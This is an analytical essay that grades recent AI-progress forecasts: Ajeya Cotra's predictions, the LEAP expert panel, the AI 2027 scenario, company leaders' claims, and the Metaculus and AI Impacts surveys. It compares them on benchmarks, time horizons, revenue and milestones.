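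Ajeya Cotra came third. She had registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. When she graded them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Like everyone else, she had underestimated revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion.

Cotra thought that in earlier years she had done the opposite, underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI would be. She hadn't written those forecasts down, so nobody can check. If her memory is right, correcting her 2025 benchmark forecasts for those earlier errors would have made almost all of them worse.

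Cotra's forecasts for 2026, published in January, went wrong in the other direction. The main one was about the time horizon, which METR measures by giving AI systems tasks that skilled people have also done. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. The longest horizon measured when she made the forecast was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and if that continued, they would reach slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Growth had recently looked faster, so Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

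Cotra withdrew this forecast less than two months later. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Still, Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that were longer than eight hours. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found a year-end horizon of 24 hours plausible and guessed it would be more than 100 hours.

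METR has since built a harder set of tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, METR's usual headline measure, the horizon would reach roughly 50 hours by the end of December at that rate. Cotra's January forecast would then be too low by a factor of two, and her March estimate too high by about the same factor. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and "a working week" is imprecise.

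Extrapolating only the recent trend would have worked better than either. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons for models released in 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months. At that pace from mid-January, the time horizon would reach 47 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had noticed the faster trend but gave it little weight. Her error came from how she combined two trends, so a general correction for pessimism might not have helped.

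Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was closer. The top score was 154 in January, and she expected 169 by the end of the year. Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. She forecast revenue of $110 billion, with a 60% interval from $60 billion to $300 billion. She describes this as growth of about five times, the same as her best guess for 2025, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion, and five times would be about $150 billion.

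Cotra also listed five things that AI probably would not be able to do by the end of 2026. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September seems to be a clear counterexample, although it used millions of dollars of computing, and she had in mind a budget similar to a person's pay for the same task. She expected to be wrong about one of the five, so this result alone doesn't show that the list was too pessimistic.

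Two other forecasters who already expected fast progress also shortened their timelines in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Both relied partly on the same METR measurements as Cotra, so the three revisions should count as a single surprise.

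### What LEAP's panel expected

LEAP recruits people policymakers might consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, plus about 60 superforecasters. Its clearest miss is its forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute will use the best score during the period, so the 2026 result will be at least 33%.

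The reader who pointed out how small the benchmark was also noted that the previous leaders had each solved one problem, but not always the same one, so together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was a large gain over any one of them but only two more than their combined total. A forecaster who had looked at the combined total might have gone above 14% without assuming a breakthrough.

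LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative because they show the rate of progress the panel assumed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, but on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

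| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public's forecast was already too low before the survey closed, and AI had covered most of the distance to the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts with more than seven months left. Those two groups seem to have assumed something close to the older trend. From 1.5 hours in April, doubling every seven months gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December, while doubling every 3.5 months gives about 8. Both figures assume that 80% horizons grow at the same rate as 50% horizons.

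The 80% horizon has probably passed all three forecasts. Early in 2026, the best 50% horizon was about eight times the best 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about five hours, though METR's new tasks may have changed the ratio.

The experts' answers about the eight-hour horizon are harder to defend. Their medians imply that the horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026, to 3.4 hours, and then take until about 2030 to reach 8 hours, little more than one further doubling. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that growth would take only about nine months. The two medians may come from different people, and a panellist could expect progress to slow sharply. Superforecasters also assumed a slowdown, though a milder one.

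An older LEAP forecast also looks too low. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Cotra estimates that a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to about 85% on the same FrontierMath problems, or perhaps 80% in practice. AI passed 169 in November 2026. If her conversion is even roughly right, AI reached the level experts forecast for 2030 about four years early.

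These misses are on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much weaker results on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with two AI companies' internal figures. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A panellist whose forecast for METR's benchmark was too low may therefore have had a reasonably accurate view of how much work AI can do in an ordinary office.

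### How far LEAP has moved

LEAP's panellists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 in both the first wave, in mid-2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026. They spread their probability over a ten-point scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average levels from the two waves.

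| Expected impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Eighth wave | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half of the gap between them. Their most common top choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But individual participants moved in both directions. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

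The institute will never score this question, because it considers the answer subjective. The revisions show that superforecasters have been adjusting, but not whether the first forecasts were too low or the second ones are better. In the XPT, superforecasters expected less progress on AI benchmarks than domain experts did. In LEAP's eighth wave, they expected eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was slightly earlier, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Someone who now raises superforecasters' numbers because of the XPT may be correcting an error that the group has already reduced.

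### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same.

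On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The institute poses the problem in four versions, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean had verified. If the experts' 10% forecast for 2027 assumed a steady chance over time, they gave AI only about a 4–5% chance of doing the mathematics this soon.

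But the forecast also depended on what the Clay Mathematics Institute would report and how a panel would judge AI's contribution. Under the terms Murphy and colleagues give, the question resolves as yes if there are credible reports by the institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial AI help, and as no otherwise. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been achieved without AI.

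The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how much these terms can matter. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, looked up the rules and found that the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a problem solved only after publication in a suitable outlet, at least a two-year wait, and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave a 2% chance by 2027, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

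On Mayland's reading, the answer for 2027 will be no, even though AI solved the problem in 2026, because two years from September 2026 is September 2028. The experts' 10% would then count as slightly too high. The answer for 2030 will probably be yes, which would make their 20% too low. But the institute took seven years after publication to award the prize for the one problem solved earlier, and the same delay would run to 2033. On a looser reading, a statement by the institute that someone has found a solution might be enough without the prize. The day after the announcement, TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that the institute had not accepted the proof.

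Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. The dispute should matter little to LEAP's question, because the two mathematicians had also used AI and the question covers AI assistance as well as independent solutions.

The 2030 forecast is the most useful for judging the panel, because the two-year rule distorts it less. The median expert gave a 20% chance to an event that now looks likely to meet the terms on time. This is a moderate surprise, and a quarter of the experts had given it at least 50%. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his team and a group of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. Sceptics dismissed this as company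 talk or didn't mention it, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who thought AI was still very far from contributing. Hassabis was wrong about which company would do it, but his date was only a few months off. Mayland said Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast more than anything else, and he had expected others to give it more weight.

### Does recruitment explain the difference?

The AI Digest's respondents volunteered because they followed AI, while LEAP chose its experts for their standing. The evidence that enthusiasts forecast AI progress well and established experts don't is weaker than it looks.

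The two groups forecast different things in different years. The AI Digest's results are for 2025, and LEAP's misses are mostly about 2026, when coding ability rose faster than many people expected. Cotra's forecasts are a good check because she did very well in the 2025 survey and expected fast progress. Her forecasts were too high on most benchmarks for 2025 and too low on time horizons for 2026. If the year alone could reverse her errors, it could also explain part of the gap between the groups.

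Differences within each group don't suggest that recruitment is the explanation either. AI Digest respondents with shorter timelines were not clearly more or less accurate than those with longer ones, although even those with longer timelines expected faster progress than most of LEAP's panel. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, so the panel's forecasts aren't low just because it includes economists.

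How well informed forecasters are may matter more than how enthusiastic they are. The AI Digest gave its respondents the current score on each benchmark and, for most benchmarks, a human score for comparison. Two-thirds of those on the leaderboard also answered after o3 had shown how fast scores could rise. When the information was wrong or out of date, as on Cybench and revenue, the same respondents' forecasts were far too low. LEAP's panellists also received background figures, but in the eighth wave their median forecasts matched a trend that had been out of date for about two years.

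LEAP's record is also still small. The institute has published forecasts on topics including electricity use, robotaxis, hiring and drug discovery, and most of these questions remain open. The early results come mainly from measures on which AI improved quickly, while a forecast that was too high for 2026 can't be confirmed as wrong until the year ends.

A fairer comparison will soon be possible. The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed a second survey on 25 January 2026, covering benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions run to the end of December, so its respondents and LEAP's panel will have made forecasts for the same year. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a betting market that uses one of the survey's questions. Early in the year, its traders were split almost evenly among the ranges from under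 3 months to 4.5 months, with the median between 3.5 and 4. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, which is within the median range, so at least one group's forecast needed no correction on this question.

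## Which recent forecasts expected too much progress?

Some prominent forecasts from 2023 to 2026 expected AI to advance faster than it did. One argument against any upward correction, based on these forecasts, is that people who had repeatedly seen AI beat expectations overcorrected. If so, raising their forecasts further would make them less accurate.

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI might come to do all of a company's coding in early 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year.

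### What a scenario claims

A scenario describes one of many possible paths, so its writers can consider it their best single guess and still expect most of its details to be wrong. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they had thought 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that their median dates were later.

A forecaster's most likely year for a milestone can be years away from their median. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with smaller chances for each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The forecaster gives a 74% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2027, so its absence then would not show that the forecast was wrong.

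Several newspapers confused these numbers in early 2026 when they reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model, which by default used Eli Lifland's assumptions, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than the articles implied.

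If several milestones in a row arrived after a forecaster's median dates, that would be evidence that the forecaster expected too much progress. It makes more sense to judge a scenario by how fast events are moving along the path it describes. Company leaders often make public claims without giving a probability, so a miss is mainly useful for deciding how much to discount that person's next claim.

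### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The paper gives each quantity a "pace of progress", which is 1 if events moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion about six months later, in October. By that rough calculation, its valuation grew at about 40% of the predicted pace.

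| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | central path of the authors' model | 1.04 times the pace |
| AI's speed-up of AI research, end of 2025 | well above its early-2025 level | about the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 |

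Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how the measures are combined. The authors averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, then across categories, which gave 58–66%. They did this to keep computing power, which was mostly on schedule and made up seven of the 15 predictions, from dominating the overall result. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

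The scenario clearly overpredicted progress on SWE-bench Verified. It expected the score to rise 13 points from 72% by mid-2025, but the score rose only 2.5 points. The time-horizon forecast is more complicated to grade because the forecasters had also shared a graph that contained an error and showed faster growth. Progress was only 66% as fast as on that graph.

The research speed-up looked bad partly because AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the starting point. A randomised trial by METR had found that experienced software developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, and AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how useful AI had been when it published its forecast. Suppose it had first thought that AI was making research 20% faster in April 2025, then later decided that the true figure was 5% in April and 20% in December. The speed-up would have quadrupled,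 but measured from the original estimate there would have been no progress. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project accepted that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

Most of the descriptive predictions held up. Computer-using agents appeared but struggled to attract many users, while coding agents became useful at work. But the scenario gave its leading company a 3–9 month lead over its rivals, and the authors now think the real lead among American companies was two months at most.

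### The grade improves

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports an August 2026 regrading of the scenario, which puts progress at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on the measures and the averaging method.

Some of the improvement came from a change in which predictions AI Futures Project counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the second evaluation because they were old, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the average. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. The difference between the two grades therefore doesn't show how much AI progress sped up between the evaluations.

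The largest error in August was on public concern about AI, which did not increase in the chosen survey. The scenario's mid-2026 section also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power, but the authors saw no sign of that. It was more accurate in putting China's best models about six months behind, close to the seven months in an analysis the authors cite.

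We can turn these grades into delays. At 65% of the predicted pace, events at the end of 2025 were about three months behind the scenario, which was then nine months old. At 70–90%, events in mid-August 2026 were two to five months behind. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, put the delay at about one month in September 2025, but the earliest predictions were probably the easiest to get right.

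In November the research speed-up, one of the measures that had lagged most, moved ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later.

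This result is much less certain than a benchmark score. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the lead over the scenario would shrink or disappear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only one company, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

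Still, the speed-up was a large surprise to the AI 2027 team. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. AI 2027 had overestimated the pace of progress, and a model the team published a year later apparently underestimated it.

### Timelines that moved out and back

The authors' predicted dates for AGI changed in a similar way. The table uses their current definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

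| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024–January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the second half of that year, Lifland moved his median earlier by three years. He attributes the change to early results from the group's own timelines model and to higher RE-Bench scores than he had expected. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027, where it had been since late 2022.

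Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their timelines during 2025, but only partly because of slow progress. Kokotajlo changed his because of an argument about how much work remains between doing well on benchmarks and replacing a programmer. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after METR's trial and after correcting mistakes in the timelines model, then to 2035 after seeing early results from the model that replaced it. Fixing a model is a good reason to change a forecast, but it is not evidence that AI progressed more slowly than forecast.

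In 2026 forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. By April, the time horizons of new models had kept growing at the faster rate seen since 2024, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one. AI Futures Project also gave some weight to company researchers who had stood by their short timelines. In November the *Q3.5* update reported that all its authors thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their probabilities for AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so at least one of them was back to a date like Kokotajlo's in 2024.

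Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also became less sceptical. In late 2025, its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction about a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress far above existing trends. METR's trend then implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, well short of the working week that METR has since reported. In 2026, Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that its author now expected faster progress. The author estimated that time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the author estimated that horizons were still only a third to a half as long as on METR's.

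In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's assessment much as Lifland's group does. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. She had not seen the unredacted report either, so her agreement is a second interpretation of the same evidence.

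None of the median forecasts in the table can be checked yet, because AGI has not arrived. If the 2026 revisions are right, the later dates forecast in 2025 were too cautious.

### What company leaders predicted

Leaders' claims are easier to grade from the original wording than from headlines, because a single word can change the verdict. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably takes this to mean code at Anthropic, and judges that it was still not true seven months later. Amodei also said that AI "might" be writing essentially all code within 12 months, but that claim is too hedged to count as a miss.

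Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, was similarly careful when he wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, counts this as missed, which seems fair for most kinds of work. Coding is a partial exception, because Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and $2.5 billion by the following February. By August 2026, according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), Altman admitted he had been too ambitious and blamed the slow transition on people's old habits.

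Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. During 2025 he moved the deadline back a year. *2025 in AI predictions* records him saying that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

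| Claim | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: first agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Mostly missed, partly true of coding |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk: digital superintelligence "for sure" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Open |
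| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |

Anthropic's forecast is the most important of those still unresolved. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research proposes counting the prediction as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do most remote scientific research and do the vast majority of remote office work.

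According to the same post, if Anthropic is right, AI should have made research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about four times in April, which would put progress ahead of that schedule. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was only two times, which would put it well behind. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, so the lower number may be closer, but the evidence is inconclusive.

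Lists of famous predictions also overstate how often leaders are wrong. AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" ones, and of the five it has settled, only the prediction of Olympiad gold came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, instead grades all its own predictions. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. Without stated probabilities, even this record can't show that the report expected too much progress, because 33 hits would be about right if it had given each prediction an even chance.

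### Did forecasters overcorrect?

A forecast is an overcorrection only if the forecaster raised it because earlier forecasts were too low. Many of the forecasts of fast progress did not arise that way. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, before the benchmark misses of 2022. Musk and Amodei have no published record of underestimating AI to compensate for. These forecasters have long expected fast progress, so their misses are not evidence about what happens when a cautious panel corrects itself.

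Lifland is a better test, because he did move his dates earlier after underestimating AI. But when he published AI 2027, he set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than his model's December 2028, in case the model was wrong. In August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better. He also moved the new model's date later, by a smaller amount, and within three months METR's report suggested that the new model had predicted progress that was too slow.

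The benchmark evidence also comes from overlapping sources, which weakens it. AI 2027 and the AI Digest's survey both expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, but Lifland co-wrote AI 2027 and helped run the survey, so their errors are hardly independent.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes the best case against the overcorrection argument. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts on LEAP's panel, argues that over the previous 18 months mostly only company leaders were too optimistic, and "only a little". He thinks someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well, while most other groups expected much slower progress than occurred. For example, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such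 as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Comparing months with decades is not quite fair, though, because AI 2027 was only 16 months old in August 2026. Nothing in it could have been more than 16 months late, whereas a forecast of 2054 can be wrong by almost 30 years. Ratios of actual to predicted time avoid this problem. At 70–90% of the predicted pace, events take 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario, while the mathematics result took less than a tenth of the time the researchers expected. The mathematics error is still much larger, but mathematics was the most surprising subject and the one where Todd's case looks strongest.

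Company leaders did worse on this scale. If something they promise within six months takes 18, it has taken three times as long as predicted, which is as large an error as a milestone arriving in a third of the predicted time. "Only a little" fairly describes how much AI 2027 overestimated progress, but it understates the leaders' error.

The other part of the reply is that lagging measures can catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that annualised AI revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* called this his clearest miss, when the best figure was $60 billion, and in June *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* still put revenue well below his prediction. Todd's figure of $100 billion by July would make the prediction almost exactly right if the prediction covers OpenAI and Anthropic together. If it meant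 one company, even Anthropic fell short, at about $65 billion in September. AI 2027 had forecast $38 billion for its largest company by then.

In the scenario, the leading company reaches a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026, and it is not clear that any company has. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) lists OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion in July, but Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI, so OpenAI may be the wrong company to compare.

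Time horizons were on pace with the AI 2027 forecast but may now have fallen behind it. A central path from the original AI 2027 model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the current horizon is around five hours, it must still double between four and five times to get there. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take until spring 2028, unless the acceleration at Anthropic shortens the doubling time. The path gets much steeper towards the end, so the forecast's good results over its first nine months were weak evidence about the rest. The same is true of any forecast that AI will speed up its own development, because such forecasts differ most from a simple trend in the period that has not arrived yet.

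## Should every kind of AI forecast be corrected equally?

AI forecasts have missed in different directions. According to AI Futures Project, the combined forecast in AI Digest's survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Raising every forecast would have improved the one for revenue but worsened the one for public concern.

Forecasters could instead make separate corrections for benchmarks, robotics, adoption, economic effects and public response. But each correction would be based on only a fraction of an already small record of past forecasts, and it would help only if the differences between domains last.

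### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Javier Prieto analysed these in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. For each question he took the crowd's final forecast and checked the percentile at which the result fell. In a statistical test, these percentiles did not clearly differ from the even spread that calibrated forecasts produce. The tournament as a whole therefore gave no reason for a correction.

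Splitting the questions by type gave a different answer.

| Type | Example | Forecasts, compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Too low |
| Computing hardware | Performance per dollar of graphics chips | Too high |
| Publications | New papers in one area of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, perhaps by chance |

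If the types of forecast did not really differ, a gap as large as the one between benchmarks and each of the other three types would arise less than 1% of the time. A single correction for all types would have been close to zero, so the benchmark forecasts would have stayed too low and the hardware forecasts too high.

AI may be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects and the attention it gets lag behind. Prieto suggests this but has doubts. Some hardware questions were about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics chips. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they cover a period that already felt different by mid-2023.

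The forecasts that were too high were often much too high. The result fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, a range that should contain four times as many results. The forecasters therefore needed wider ranges as well as lower medians.

Peter Mühlbacher asked Prieto whether the benchmark bias would last and whether the differences between types of forecast were a statistical artefact. Prieto stood by his benchmark finding but thought the evidence on the other types was much weaker, because they had fewer questions and some of the biggest misses had temporary causes, such as the spike in chip prices.

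Later results support him only in part. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants had also underestimated benchmark scores, but the AI Digest's respondents came close on most benchmarks for 2025. On economic questions, XPT participants had forecast too high, while Epoch AI found that the AI Digest's respondents had forecast only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. Adjusting the 2025 forecasts for the XPT's errors would have raised benchmark forecasts that needed little change and lowered a revenue forecast that was already far too low. Part of the problem is that the label "economic" covers measures that can move quite differently, such as the weight of technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index, which the XPT asked about, and the sales of three AI companies.

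### How AI researchers did by type of task

The survey group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about a wider range of tasks, including physical ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which researchers forecast when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. Each milestone was put to a random subset of respondents, in some cases as few as 24.

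The research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the survey in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten milestones, when the researchers had expected about nine. However, the median dates were too early for some tasks and too late for others. AI had reached only four of the eight milestones whose median dates had passed. It had not reached folding laundry or three video-game milestones: beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players and learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play. AI had also reached six milestones well before their median dates. Five involved language, speech or code, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, and the sixth was making a video from a photograph.

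Rethink Priorities also tested how applying the same correction to every forecast would have changed the results. The researchers' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, and 0.26 if they had expected everything 1.5 times later. The method rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%, so small differences mean little, but a general correction in either direction seems to make the forecasts less accurate. Swapping the dates among the milestones at random gave a score of 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of what would come first.

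When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the forecasts looked much worse. Asterisk counted nine milestones reached early, eight of them before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance. Six of the nine involved answering questions, explaining moves in a game, or writing an essay or code. Asterisk counted none as late, but none could have been late yet, because it was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024, for Angry Birds. AI had also reached three of the nine before the survey began, including winning at poker in 2019, which the researchers expected in 2027. Predicting a future date for something AI had already done shows how little many respondents knew about AI outside their own specialities, which is a different problem from misjudging the pace of progress.

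More of the forecasts can be checked now. The medians below are those given by Asterisk.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | All 12 problems solved, December 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | Reached in 2026 |
| Beat the best human runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | Faster pace over 21 km, April 2026 |
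| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | 2027 | 99% success in unfamiliar homes, July 2026 |

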